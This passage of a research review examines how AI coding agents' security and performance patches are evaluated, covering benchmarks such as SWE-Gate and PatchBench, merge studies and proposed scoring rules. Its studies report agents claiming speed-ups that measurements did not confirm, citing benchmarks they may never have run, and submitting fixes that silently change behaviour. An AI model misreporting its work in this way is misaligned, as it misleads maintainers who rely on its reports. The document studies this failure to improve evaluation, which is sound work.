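A program then runs the tests on each version of the code and keeps the task only if the results are as follows:

| Version | Functional test | Constraint test |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | Passes | Not needed |
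| Code with the planted bug | Fails | Not needed |
| Repair that breaks the constraint | Passes | Fails |
| Repair that satisfies the constraint | Passes | Passes |

A patch can fix the bug but break the constraint (third row), or fix the bug without breaking the constraint (fourth row). The researchers also inspected every remaining task by hand. The benchmark has 303 tasks from 75 Python projects.

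In one task, a program saves a table of data in the format of Stata, a statistics package. It should raise an error if the table contains a type of data that Stata can't store, such as complex numbers. The constraint is that the error message must name the type. Simplified, the two repairs look like this:

```python
# passes the functional test only
raise NotImplementedError("unsupported data type")

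# passes both tests
raise NotImplementedError(f"unsupported data type: {dtype}")
```

He and colleagues tested four models in mini-SWE-agent and told them about the constraint in the prompt. The models produced 644 patches that passed the functional tests, but 221 of those (34.3%) broke the constraint. GPT-5.5 did best, but 67 of its 227 working patches (29.5%) broke it.

The three stronger models had particular trouble with constraints that required a fix to cover related cases as well as the reported one, and 37–54% of their working patches broke these constraints. Many incomplete security fixes also miss related cases. The models did better with constraints that required them to distinguish a missing value from an empty one, which 18–26% of their working patches broke.

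### Changes that are harmless or intended

Some of these failures may not matter much. An error message that doesn't name the data type would harm few users, whereas the first Pydantic patch would have broken other people's programs. SWE-Gate gives both kinds of failure the same weight.

SWE-Gate also moves each constraint to a project whose maintainers may never have asked for it. The researchers checked that the constraints made sense in the new projects, but the maintainers might still have merged some of the 221 patches. The result is therefore better evidence that agents fail to follow explicit requirements than that maintainers would reject their patches.

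A security fix has to change how the program responds to an attack, so PatchBench compares outputs only on benign inputs. SWE-NFI instead leaves out tasks that need a change in behaviour.

SWE-NFI's checks could still reject a harmless change, because the researchers confirmed only that the checks accept the developers' version. Gatti Pinheiro's security tests had the same weakness, but correcting them raised success rates by at most 7 percentage points. If SWE-NFI's checks are about as strict as those tests were before correction, most of the failures are real.

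### Does stating the constraint help?

He and colleagues also ran every task without mentioning the constraint in the prompt. The table shows how many of the 303 tasks each model completed, with the counts for these extra runs worked out from the published percentages:

| Model | Fixed the bug, constraint not stated | Fixed the bug, constraint stated | Also met the constraint, not stated | Also met the constraint, stated |
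|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 229 | 227 | 125 | 160 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 217 | 187 | 110 | 120 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 212 | 202 | 115 | 130 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48 | 28 | 10 | 13 |
| Total | 706 | 644 | 360 | 423 |

Stating the constraint reduced the share of working patches that broke it from 49% to 34% and increased the number of fully successful patches by 63. GPT-5.5 accounted for 35 of the additional successes and fixed almost as many bugs as before. GPT-5.4-mini gained only 10 and fixed 30 fewer bugs, perhaps because the extra requirement made the task harder. Each model tried each task only once under each condition, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

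General requests for better code seem less useful. *Beyond Passing Tests* reports that, for every model tested, asking for high-quality code in a single request increased the number of maintainability problems found by an automatic analyser. The review also cites SusVibes, a benchmark on which most of the agents' working solutions were insecure even when the request included hints about the vulnerability.

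A team can also generate several versions and let a program choose among them. The review tested a selection method that relied heavily on the analyser's results. At the same cost, this method did at least as well as quality prompts in nearly all comparisons, including on measures it didn't use for selection. But these tests mostly involved writing new code, so the advantage may be smaller for patches to existing projects.

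## Does a merged fix do what it claims?

People often judge coding agents by the share of their pull requests that projects merge. A merge shows that someone responsible for the software accepted the change, which no benchmark can show. But unless that person checked that the fix works, the merge is not good evidence that it does. There is now some evidence that people often merge performance fixes without checking this.

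### 1,262 performance fixes on GitHub

Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, studied performance fixes from AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub. They used the part of the dataset that covers projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) up to October 2025, and narrowed it down in three steps:

```text
71,677   pull requests from six agents
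 7,660   described a performance fix, according to a text filter
 1,613   were performance fixes, according to language models
 1,262   were performance fixes, according to the researchers
```

A pull request counted only if its main change was meant to reduce the product's running time, memory use or use of another resource. Pull requests that sped up test pipelines, or that added features and mentioned performance, didn't count.

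Projects had closed 1,105 of the 1,262 fixes, merging 625 of those (57%) and rejecting the other 480. Nearly half of the merges came within an hour. Of the rejections, 61% had no stated reason and only 3% included a request for a measurement. The most common stated reasons were inactivity (9%), incorrect or slower code (8%), a design the maintainers didn't want (6%) and doubts about the benefit (6%).

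Agents changed tests in 37% of the fixes, but only 11% of the fixes came with a performance test or benchmark.

### A scheduling fix merged in 1.1 hours

One of the merged fixes was for cal.com, an open-source scheduling program. Its `getSlots` function, which works out the available appointment times, took about 6 seconds to handle hundreds of date ranges. For each possible time, it searched every slot boundary it had stored. Devin, a commercial coding agent, made it search a sorted list from the end and stop at the first match. Simplified, the change looks like this:

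```js
// before: look at every boundary
for (const b of boundaries)
    if (b < start) previous = b;

// after: search a sorted list backwards and stop early
for (let i = sorted.length - 1; i >= 0; i--)
    if (sorted[i] < start) { previous = sorted[i]; break; }
```

Devin reported that the time fell to about 70 milliseconds, making the function 85 times faster. It also added a test that builds up to 2,000 date ranges and fails if the function takes two seconds or more. Three minutes after Devin opened the pull request, a maintainer suggested lowering the limit to one second. A second maintainer approved the change, and the first merged it 1.1 hours after the pull request was opened, but nobody reported repeating the measurement.

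The claim is plausible, and the test is better than most because it runs automatically on a fairly large input. It would catch a return to the old search. But even with a one-second limit, the function could slow from 70 milliseconds to 14 times that and still pass.

A quick merge can also let through a fix that does nothing. The owner of wavesurfer.js, a library that draws audio waveforms, merged a 19-line fix from Codex after four minutes. The fix was meant to save frequency data so that zooming doesn't recompute it. The new code compares a saved value with the current audio but never sets the saved value, so it recomputes the data every time it draws decoded audio.

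### Running the fixes again

Qi and colleagues re-ran some rejected fixes and some merged ones, using a different method for each:

| | Rejected fixes | Merged fixes |
|---|---|---|
| How they chose them | The pull request reported a measurement | The fix changed a test and was practical to run in isolation |
| Fixes that ran | 23 | 30 |
| Workload | One per fix, usually written by an agent | The same operation at three input sizes |
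| Runs of each version | 3 | 12 at each size |
| Claim held | 6 | 18 |
| Faster, but less than claimed | 4 | 3 |
| Failed | 13 | 9 |

For the rejected fixes, an agent running Claude Opus built the old and new code in the same container and timed both. It knew what the pull request claimed but not whether the project had merged it. If the pull request had no usable workload or test, the agent wrote a small workload for the changed code, as it did for 16 of the 23 fixes. A claim held if the measured gain was at least half the claimed gain:

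```text
measured speed-up − 1  ≥  (claimed speed-up − 1) / 2

a claim of 2×     needs at least 1.5×
a claim of 85×    needs at least 43×
```

If a pull request gave no number, the new code had to be at least 1.2 times faster.

Six of the 13 failed fixes made the program slower. One was said to make a function in Rsbuild, a build tool, 2 to 7 times faster, but on 1,000 file paths the new version took two and a half times as long. For a fix to an add-on for Blender, a 3D graphics program, the "before" and "after" timings both came from the same version of the code. In two cases, the code didn't contain the change the pull request described.

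The agent wrote most of the tests itself, so some of these fixes might have done better on the workloads they were meant for. The figure of 6 out of 23 is therefore better evidence that false claims are common than of how common they are.

The researchers tested the merged fixes more carefully. They ran the old and new versions of the code in the order old, new, new, old, so that gradual changes in the machine's speed would affect both about equally. A fix counted as doing what it claimed if it made the code at least 5% faster on the largest input and the difference was statistically significant. If the pull request claimed a particular speed-up, the measurement also had to be consistent with that claim.

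Of the 30 merged fixes, 18 did what they claimed, 3 were faster but by less than claimed, and 9 showed no significant gain or were slower. Only 10 of the 30 had claimed a specific speedup, and only 4 of those reached it. The other 14 successes had claimed no specific speedup and only had to be 5% faster to count.

The two sets of results can't show whether merged fixes work more often than rejected ones, because they used different selection methods and rules. The failure rate for merged fixes is also uncertain. Even in a random sample, 9 failures out of 30 would be consistent with a true rate from about 15% to 49%. This sample wasn't random, and it favoured small, self-contained changes, whose gains can easily disappear. The agents also date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

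### New code that gives different answers

The tests that came with the merged fixes rarely checked the speed-up. In 17 of the 28 cases where the tests also ran on the old code, they passed there too. A test from one Rsbuild pull request allowed 100 milliseconds for a job that the old code finished in about 0.04.

Qi and colleagues also generated their own tests for the changed lines and compared the outputs of both versions. In 14 of the 30 merged fixes, the new code behaved differently in a way the description didn't mention. In 10 of those, it failed or gave a different result on inputs the function was supposed to handle.

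One of these fixes, in the library java-util, replaced a search through every key with a binary search, which is faster on long lists but needs the keys in order. The new version could miss a key if a program had added the keys in descending order. It was 4.8 times faster with 600 keys but 9% slower with four, which is how many the pull request's test used.

Another fix, meant to speed up the program, changed a rate limiter that blocks clients sending too many requests. Once more than 1,024 clients were active, the new version let a blocked client through, which the old version did not do.

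### Why the project's history mattered more than the evidence

Maintainers don't seem to have based their decisions on measurements, since fixes with better evidence weren't merged more often. Projects merged 51% of the fixes that had a performance test or benchmark and 58% of those that changed no tests, a difference that could be due to chance. Measurements were slightly more common in rejected fixes (20%) than in merged ones (15%), but this difference wasn't significant after accounting for which agent wrote the fix.

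A project's earlier decisions about agents predicted the outcome much better:

| Share of earlier agent pull requests that the project had merged | Performance fixes merged |
|---|---|
| 40% or less | 33% |
| Between 40% and 91% | 57% |
| More than 91% | 84% |

Part of the explanation is who decides whether to merge. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests from the account of the person using them, and that person usually merges the result. For Codex, the user made 81% of the merges. Copilot, Devin and Google's Jules use their own accounts, so someone else has to accept their work. A project may have a high merge rate simply because its owner routinely accepts what their own agent writes.

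Familiarity with an agent may also affect whether a project merges its fixes. Projects merged 37% of the fixes from agents they had never dealt with, and 70% once they had merged at least 20 pull requests from the same agent. The agent may have earned the project's trust, but the same pattern would appear if agents work better in some projects than in others.

The code itself can matter little to whether a change is merged. In crewAI, a framework for building AI agents, Devin proposed deleting two lines that it said duplicated results in a prompt. The pull request received only an automated review, and Devin closed it for inactivity eight days later. Four weeks after that, a developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved the change after seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes later.

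The code does seem to make some difference to whether a fix is merged. Merged fixes tended to replace existing code, while rejected ones more often added new code around it. The researchers also showed a language model 40 pairs of fixes without revealing which had been merged. Each pair had one merged and one rejected fix from the same agent and project. The model chose the merged fix in 33 pairs, often because it was simpler and easier to read. The model may have seen some of these pull requests in training, but the result suggests that maintainers respond to how a change looks, which is different from checking its speed.

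The kind of optimisation probably affects acceptance less than it first appears to. In *How Do Agentic AI Systems Address Performance Optimizations?*, Opu, Asaduzzaman and colleagues (2025) found that projects rejected low-level changes, such as those to compilers, much less often than changes to user interfaces. But Codex wrote over 90% of the low-level changes, and projects tend to merge its work, which may explain the difference. Qi and colleagues classified optimisations by technique and found that acceptance hardly varied, except that projects were less likely to merge fixes that only postponed work.

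### How often agents and people report checking a speed-up

In a pilot study, Peng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?*, compared performance pull requests by agents and people, using data up to August 2025. Much of the same team then repeated the comparison with a larger sample that ran to June 2026. The results of this second study appear in Peng, Calvo and colleagues (2026), *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?*

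| | Pilot: agents | Pilot: people | Larger study: agents | Larger study: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 324 | 83 | 1,130 | 1,130 |
| Reported some validation | 45.7% | 63.6% | 82.3% | 80.6% |
| Of those, relied mainly on a benchmark | 25% | 49% | 46.1% | 57.2% |
| Merged | 57% | 65% | 54.4% | 73.3% |

"Validation" here includes arguing that the new code does less work, even if nobody ran it. Agents argued this way more often than people did.

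The increase from 45.7% to 82.3% probably exaggerates how much agents improved. In the first half of the larger study's period, which covers the pilot's period, 69.5% of agents' pull requests already reported validation. The larger study used different models to label the pull requests and a mostly different sample, which could explain much of the gap.

The trend within the larger study is better evidence, because its labelling method stayed the same. In the second quarter of 2025, 31.6% of the agents' validated pull requests relied mainly on a benchmark, compared with 49.4% of people's. A year later agents had caught up, at 60.1% compared with 58.7%.

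However, neither study ran the code, so an agent could have reported a benchmark that it never ran. One pull request in the pilot reported a 7,400-fold speed-up but included no benchmark code. In the larger study, only about half of the validated pull requests included any performance figures, whether an agent or a person wrote them. Pull requests mentioned drawbacks even less often. Of 96 changes that added caching or buffering and reported a gain, such as a shorter running time, only 17 also reported using more memory.

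### What happens to agents' security pull requests

No study seems to have re-run agents' merged security fixes in this way, so the evidence from real projects is mostly about whether fixes were accepted. Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, searched 33,596 agent pull requests in AIDev for words such as "vulnerability" and "password". They read the 2,598 matches and found that 1,293 were about security. Only 506 of these fixed a vulnerability. Most of the others added security features, changed settings or updated dependencies.

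Projects merged agents' security work less often than agents' other work or people's security work:

| | Security pull requests merged | Other pull requests merged |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 61.5% | 77.3% |
| People | 79.2% | 83.5% |

Vulnerability fixes had the lowest merge rate of any type, at 53.9%. Among languages with at least 50 security pull requests, the merge rate ranged from 51.2% for Rust to 68.3% for Python. TypeScript, the most common language, had a rate of 56.5%. Ruby had a rate of 83.3%, but on only 20 pull requests.

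Siddiq and colleagues suggest that reviewers examine agents' security changes more strictly. These pull requests did stay open longer, for a median of 3.9 hours compared with about 7 minutes for agents' other work. But the merge rates for each agent point to another explanation for most of the 16-point gap:

| Agent | Share of its pull requests about security | Security merged | Other merged |
|---|---|---|---|
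| Codex | 1.3% | 86.6% | 85.8% |
| Cursor | 5.0% | 76.5% | 74.5% |
| Claude Code | 14.6% | 58.6% | 73.6% |
| Devin | 7.6% | 52.1% | 55.8% |
| Copilot | 10.0% | 49.6% | 55.5% |

Codex wrote about two-thirds of all the pull requests but only about a fifth of the security ones, and projects merged most of its pull requests on any subject. If the five agents had written the other pull requests in the same proportions as the security ones, projects would have merged about 64% of them, only slightly more than the 61.5% for security. Claude Code is the only agent whose own merge rates for security and other pull requests differ widely, but it wrote fewer than 70 security pull requests.

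Siddiq and colleagues attribute most of the gap to size, because the gap disappeared among pull requests with short descriptions. This may again reflect differences between agents. Codex's security pull requests had a median description of 42 words, compared with 336 for Copilot's, so sorting by length largely separates the two agents. Qi and colleagues found that merged and rejected performance fixes by the same agent had descriptions of similar length.

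### Reasons for rejection

The security study compared the features of merged and rejected pull requests but did not collect maintainers' stated reasons. Rejected pull requests had longer titles and changed more lines, averaging 2,720 compared with 1,873 for merged ones. Security terms in the title made little difference. The researchers' most accurate model, trained on titles and descriptions, predicted the outcome correctly 71% of the time, while always guessing "merged" would have been right about 62% of the time.

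For agents' pull requests of all kinds, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read the discussions, test results and later edits of 353 rejected cases:

| Reason for rejection | Share |
|---|---|
| Visible fault in the agent's work, such as a failing test | 35.7% |
| Workflow, such as a duplicate or an inactive request | 31.2% |
| No visible reason | 33.1% |

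*Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026), a study of 8,106 fix-related agent pull requests, links failure to merge to workflow and timing as well as to failing tests and incomplete fixes. Rejection is therefore weak evidence that a fix was wrong. Peralta and colleagues read 364 merged pull requests and in 79.1% of them found no sign that a reviewer had requested or made changes. Some reviewers may have checked the code carefully and found nothing to change, but the record can't show this.

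### How often projects later undo agents' changes

A project may revert a merged change that turns out to be faulty. Several studies have measured how often this happens with agents' work in general:

- Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, found that projects reverted 6.1% of Codex's pull requests and 14.5% of Devin's, compared with 11.5% of people's.
- *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that projects reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits (individual saved changes) and 1.6% of people's. The rate for another agent, OpenHands, was 34% higher than for people.
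- *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) counts follow-up fixes instead. Within 30 days, 4.5% of agents' merged pull requests needed one, 1.62 times the rate for people.

The rates are hard to compare because a pull request can contain many commits. They consistently show large differences between agents, but not how often projects revert security or performance fixes in particular.

Google reverted fewer than 0.5% of ECO's performance changes, but the code's owners had reviewed every one, so that rate probably doesn't apply to pull requests merged within minutes.

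No one appears to have published a revert rate for security fixes. The newsletter AppSec Santa looked for one in August 2026, found none and asked readers to send any they knew of. It also pointed out that Google's report on its Chrome fixes doesn't give the number later reverted.

Even a low revert rate would be hard to interpret, because projects revert a change only when they notice a problem with it. A security fix that blocks only the known attack can look fine for years, as the one in plexus-utils did.

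## What an adequate evaluation would include

Testing agents and developers on the same new problems could settle much of the disagreement between the three views. Existing tests each do only part of this.

### New problems, chosen at random

The tasks should be newer than the model's training data, because otherwise the agent may reproduce a published fix from that data. The safest method is to choose the agent first, wait for new vulnerability reports, and run the agent before anyone publishes a fix.

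*x.js* (Afonso, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that could supply such tasks for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a web browser. The system collects new security advisories, finds or generates an exploit for each one, and checks that the exploit works. The researchers also keep copies of the software, because 37 vulnerable versions had disappeared from the public registry by the time they collected their data.

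Newer vulnerabilities also tend to be in larger programs. The median vulnerable Node.js package had roughly 250 lines of code in 2021–2022 and 6,100 in 2026, so an old benchmark may be too easy even for a model that has never seen the fixes.

The evaluators should then draw a random sample from the new reports, because the most convenient tasks may not be typical. *Vul4Py* (2026), a set of Python vulnerabilities, includes only those that the researchers could trace to exactly one fixing commit. This gives a clean before-and-after comparison but leaves out flaws that took several attempts to fix. PatchBench is selective in the opposite direction, since it includes only flaws whose cause is far from the crash.

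### Exploits that really test the fix

To avoid the oracle-reuse problem, the evaluators should hide the exploits from the agent. They also have to check that the exploits are valid. Suppose a language model writes this exploit for a package that lets attackers run commands:

```js
exploit()  { pkg.convert("photo.png"); execSync("touch /tmp/hacked"); }
validate() { assert(fs.existsSync("/tmp/hacked")); }
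```

The script creates the file `/tmp/hacked` itself, so the attack seems to succeed whether or not the package is vulnerable. A correct patch would look like a failure. To exclude exploits like this, Afonso and colleagues check four things:

```text
1  The attacker's input enters through the package's public interface
   and reaches the dangerous operation.
2  The attack has an effect that a separate check confirms.
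3  The exploit script does not produce that effect itself.
4  The check fails if it runs before the attack.
```

They read 100 of the exploits that had passed and found all of them valid.

Tests can also be wrong in ways that favour the agent. *ExploreRepair* (2026) excludes 5 of the 40 vulnerabilities in a C and C++ benchmark because their exploit tests already passed on the unfixed program. *PATCHEVAL* (2025) tests Python, JavaScript and Go patches with exploits and unit tests, and *ExploreRepair* excludes 7 of its 176 vulnerabilities because the test code did not compile.

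### Normal behaviour and other good fixes

The test also needs benign inputs, to catch patches that break a feature. The patched program's outputs should match those of a correctly fixed version, as in PatchBench. Some programs' outputs vary between runs, so Shen and colleagues ran the fixed version three times and discarded any input whose output changed.

The test must not reject a fix just because it looks different from the reference patch. Many older datasets required an exact match, but *AgenticRepair* (2026) notes that this can penalise a working repair whose code differs. AutoPatchBench compares internal states, but comparing final outputs is safer. Shen and colleagues point out that two programs can behave identically with different internal states, so comparing those states can also reject good fixes.

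The evaluators should also ask several developers to fix each flaw independently. They can then check that every good fix passes the tests and that a few deliberately incomplete ones fail, much as SWE-Gate does with its pairs of repairs.

### One pass mark for all properties

A patch should pass only if it meets every requirement, and separate scores for each requirement can't show how many patches do. In PatchBench, Codex passed the security checks on 81.7% of tasks and the behaviour checks on 70.9%. It passed both on 59.2% of tasks, but the two separate scores would be consistent with any share from 52.6% to 70.9%.

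To pass, a security fix should stay within set limits on extra running time and memory. A speed-up should have to pass security tests, because a faster comparison of secret tokens can reopen a timing leak. Evaluators need to set the limits before they see any patches, so that they can't choose limits that favour one agent.

### What a passed check is worth

PatchBench's figures also make it possible to work out how much confidence a passed check should give. If every correct patch passes the check, then:

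```text
share of passing patches that are correct = correct patches / passing patches

before any check              59.2 / 100    = 59%
original proof of concept     59.2 / 97.2   = 61%
all attack variants           59.2 / 81.7   = 72%
```

About 93% of the wrong patches pass the original proof of concept, so passing it raises the chance that a patch is correct by less than two percentage points. The wider security check is more useful, but about 55% of the wrong patches still pass it. For 95% of passing patches to be correct, a check would have to reject about 92% of the wrong ones.

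"Correct" here means the patch passed all of PatchBench's checks. Excluding the 7.1% of passing patches that manual review found flawed would lower the 61% and 72% to about 57% and 67%.

The result also depends on what share of the patches were correct before the check. If an agent fixed easier flaws correctly 90% of the time, and the wider check still let through 55% of its wrong patches, about 94% of its passing patches would be correct. A project therefore can't apply the 72% to its own software without knowing how often the agent fixes flaws in that software correctly.

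### How many patches to test

If an agent's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent patches is (1 − *p*)^300. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect result:

```text
(1 − p)^300 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01
```

If an agent produces 300 patches without a failure, its failure rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. One failure among the 300 raises that limit to about 1.6%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 patches without a failure. PatchBench has 213 tasks and CWE-bench has 250, so even a perfect score on either would not establish a failure rate below 1%.

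This calculation assumes that the patches are a random sample of those the project will receive, that one failure doesn't make another more likely, and that the graders notice every failure. The second assumption is a problem for 1Password's 6,480 patches because they cover only six vulnerabilities. If all the patches for a vulnerability succeeded or failed together, the effective sample size would be six, and a perfect result would only put the failure rate below about 39%.

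### Timing on several machines

A speed test needs enough runs to distinguish a real gain from noise. A standard formula gives the number of runs, *n*, for each version of the program:

```text
n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variation / gain)²

variation 4%, gain 5%     n ≈ 2 × 7.84 × 0.64   ≈ 10
variation 4%, gain 1%     n ≈ 2 × 7.84 × 16     ≈ 250
```

The variation is the standard deviation of the running times, as a percentage of their average. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it misses a real gain of this size one time in five. With so few runs, a small-sample correction raises the 10 to about 11.

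The formula assumes that the run times are roughly normally distributed, that they vary equally for both versions and that the runs are independent. Runs are not independent if the processor slows down as it heats up, so evaluators should alternate between the two versions instead of finishing one before starting the other.

Extra runs on one machine can't show whether the gain would appear on another. If the gain varied between types of machine with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, an average over four types would have a standard error of about 1 point, however many times each machine ran the code. The test should therefore use several types of processor, as Chen and colleagues' audit did.

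### How often people's security fixes are wrong

To judge an agent's failure rate, a project needs a human rate to compare it with. The figure of about 12% defective, which Li and colleagues cite in their review, comes from Li and Paxson (2017), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*. Li and Paxson did not test the fixes. They searched each project's history for later commits that mentioned the vulnerability's CVE number or the original fix:

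```text
3,094   vulnerabilities with a public fix, 2005 to 2016
  682   had more than one commit
  440   had commits spread over more than a day
   50   of the 440, chosen at random, which they read by hand:
        26 incomplete fixes, 17 that introduced new errors, 4 of them both
```

The 440 vulnerabilities are 14.2% of the total. In the sample of 50, 26 fixes were incomplete and 17 introduced new errors, which correspond to about 7% and 5% of the total. Overall, 39 of the 50 had at least one of these problems, or about 11% of the total. Adding the two percentages gives 12% because it counts the four fixes with both problems twice. With a sample of only 50, anything from about 9% to 13% would be consistent with the data. Li and colleagues also describe the 5% as fixes that introduced new vulnerabilities, whereas Li and Paxson counted new errors of any kind.

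Comparing this figure directly with an agent's benchmark score would be misleading. Li and Paxson could count a defect only if someone had noticed it, corrected it and mentioned the original fix, so they expect their figure to be too low. Developers typically took about six months to complete an incomplete fix. The fixes had already been through whatever review each project used, while a benchmark usually grades an agent's patch before any review. Li and Paxson also did not select vulnerabilities for difficulty, whereas Shen and colleagues did for PatchBench.

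In *Why Not Fix It Once and for All*, Qi, Li and Wang (2026) looked for bad fixes in the US National Vulnerability Database. Among 25,113 vulnerabilities with open-source patches, they read the 1,646 records that listed more than one patch and found 641 incomplete fixes. In one of them, Linux developers had capped a count but stored it as a signed number, so a huge count could look negative and pass the check. The developers corrected this 18 days later.

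Afonso and colleagues ran their exploits on the fixed versions of Node.js packages. Of the 906 they could run, 94 were still exploitable. Some of these may not reflect bad fixes, because when an advisory did not name the fixed version, the researchers had to search the project's history for a likely one.

| Study | How the researchers found bad fixes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qi, Li and Wang | Several patches in the database record | 2.6% incomplete |
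| Li and Paxson | Later commits that mentioned the first fix | About 7% incomplete |
| Afonso and colleagues | Running an existing exploit on the fixed version | 10% still exploitable |
| Iranmanesh and colleagues | Writing new exploits by hand | 40% with a possible gap |

The software differs between these studies, but much of the range probably reflects how thoroughly the researchers searched. When Li and Paxson searched project histories as well as the database, the share of vulnerabilities with several commits rose from 11.5% to 22.0%. Agents' scores also depend on how thorough the checks are, so a fair comparison with these figures has to use the same method for both.

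The developers in the human baseline should get the same information as the agents. The official fix can't serve as the human baseline if it also defines the right answer, because it would automatically score 100%. The evaluators should also record whether the developers used AI. Of the 245 Node.js patches from 2026 that Afonso and colleagues measured, 12 credited an AI tool, and the developers of others may have used one without disclosing it.

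Experts should grade all the patches without knowing whether an agent or a developer wrote them. Wang and colleagues consider expert review usually reliable but too slow for large backlogs. The slowness matters less in an evaluation of a few hundred patches. The evaluators would need about 200 patches each from agents and developers to distinguish a 20% failure rate from a 10% one, with the same error limits as in the timing calculation.

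### Cost, including the reviewer's time

The evaluation should report the full cost per correct patch for both the agent and the developers, including failed runs, automatic checks and review, because the price of running an agent can be a small part of the total. In P2Patch's experiments, GPT-5.6-luna cost $0.16 per vulnerability, or about $16 for all 101. Reviewers rejected 26 of its finished patches. If each took 45 minutes to review, as in Zhang and colleagues' study of Claude Code, reviewing the rejected patches alone would have taken about 20 hours.

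### Credit for declining when unsure

An agent should be able to decline a task and leave it to a person. Benchmarks usually give no patch and a convincing wrong patch the same score of zero, even though the wrong patch can do more harm. PatchBench's published rates show how much this hides:

| Agent and model | Correct | Stopped the crash but wrong | Did not stop the crash, or no patch |
|---|---|---|---|
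| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 126 | 81 | 6 |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94 | 72 | 47 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 90 | 115 | 8 |
| RoboDuck, GPT-5.6 Sol | 63 | 36 | 114 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 solved nearly the same number of tasks, but GPT-5 produced 43 more patches that would mislead someone who checked only whether the crash had stopped.

A scoring rule could give 1 point for a correct patch, 0 for declining and −*k* for a wrong patch that stops the crash. An agent whose patch has a probability *p* of being correct then gains from submitting it only if:

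```text
p − k(1 − p) > 0,   which means   p > k / (1 + k)

k = 1     submit if p is above 50%
k = 2     submit if p is above 67%
k = 4     submit if p is above 80%
```

With *k* = 1, Codex would score 45 and RoboDuck 27. With *k* = 2, Codex would score −36 and RoboDuck −9, so RoboDuck would rank higher. Evaluators should set *k* according to how much harm a wrong patch would do.

RoboDuck, Theori's system from DARPA's competition, lets the model end a run if it isn't confident. But a run also ends when a patch fails to apply, so RoboDuck's many missing patches are not good evidence of the model's judgement. About 64% of RoboDuck's patches that stopped the crash were correct, compared with 61% of Codex's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

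An evaluation should report separately how often the agent wrote a correct patch, wrote a wrong one, or declined to write one. Leaving out missing patches can make an agent look more effective than it is. In P2Patch's experiments, GPT-5.6-luna's accepted patches blocked an average of 90.9% of the held-out exploits that the official fixes block, but the average drops to 59.4% if vulnerabilities without an accepted patch count as zero. Reviewers had rejected most of the missing patches, and none was reported missing because the agent had declined to write one.

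Evaluators should also ask the agent, before the hidden tests run, for the probability that its patch is correct. In a well-calibrated agent, for example, about 90% of the patches it gives a 90% chance of being correct are correct. A team could then have an expert review the patches with the lowest probabilities first.

### Which tests meet which requirements

| Requirement | Tests that meet it, at least partly | Main gap |
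|---|---|---|
| New problems | CWE-bench (newly inserted flaws), PatchBench (old flaws in rewritten code), 1Password (recent flaws) | The flaws are artificial, or their fixes are already public |
| Hidden exploits | PatchBench, CWE-bench, P2Patch | The researchers already know the flaw or its fix |
| Normal behaviour | PatchBench, CWE-bench, PATCHEVAL, Vul4Py | Ordinary tests may not reach the changed code |
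| Accepting other good fixes | PatchBench (manual review of 18 rejected patches) | Few other tests have checked this |
| Several machines | Chen and colleagues' audit | It was a separate audit of existing benchmarks |
| One pass mark | PatchBench (security and behaviour), GSO (speed and correct output), SWE-Gate (bug fix and reviewer's request) | None combines security and speed |
| Human baseline | GSO and SWE-fficiency (experts' speed-ups) | None has developers and agents fix the same new security flaws |
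| Cost | PatchBench, P2Patch, 1Password | They report the agent's cost but not the reviewer's time |
| Credit for declining | None | A missing patch usually counts as a failure |

None of these tests appears to measure whether agents can identify their own incorrect fixes. Researchers could check this with little extra work by asking the agents to rate their confidence in each patch and comparing the ratings with the results of the hidden tests already in use.

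## When to accept a change without expert review

Expert review is worth its cost for some kinds of change and not for others, so a project can decide separately for each kind. A simple rule is to skip review if the expected damage from a wrong change is less than the cost of reviewing it plus the cost of waiting for the review:

```text
p   chance that a change is wrong even though it passed the automatic checks
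C   cost of a wrong change
R   cost of the review
D   cost of the delay while the change waits

skip review if   p × C  <  R + D
```

The rule assumes that reviewers catch every wrong change. If they catch only a share *r*, the left side falls to *r* × *p* × *C*. In P2Patch's experiments, reviewers accepted 22 patches that failed to block a known exploit.

### A memory error, an authorisation fix and a speed-up

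The figures in this table are illustrative, not measured:

| Change | p | C | p × C | R | D | R + D | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local memory error | 2% | $20,000 | $400 | $100 | $450 | $550 | Skip review |
| Authorisation fix | 15% | $200,000 | $30,000 | $400 | $3,000 | $3,400 | Review |
| Speed-up with the same outputs | 20% | $500 | $100 | $100 | $100 | $200 | Skip review |

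For example, a memory error in a company's internal tool might come from a missing length check that an agent can add in one place. A review would take less than an hour, but the patch would wait three days for a free engineer. If each day of delay costs $150 and the review itself costs $100, the total is $550. Skipping review then makes sense if *p*, the probability that it would prevent a $20,000 loss, is below $550 / $20,000, or 2.75%.

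That limit is hard to meet. Manual review found flaws in 7.1% of the Codex patches that had passed all of PatchBench's checks, and at that rate the expected damage would be $1,420. The rate may well be lower for local errors, because PatchBench includes only flaws with a distant cause, but the company would have to measure it. It would need about 108 patches in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate was below 2.75%.

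More users wouldn't necessarily change the decision. If the same code were in a product with 50 times as many users, *C* and *D* might both rise 50-fold. The cost of the review itself would then hardly matter, and the limit would fall only to about 2.3%.

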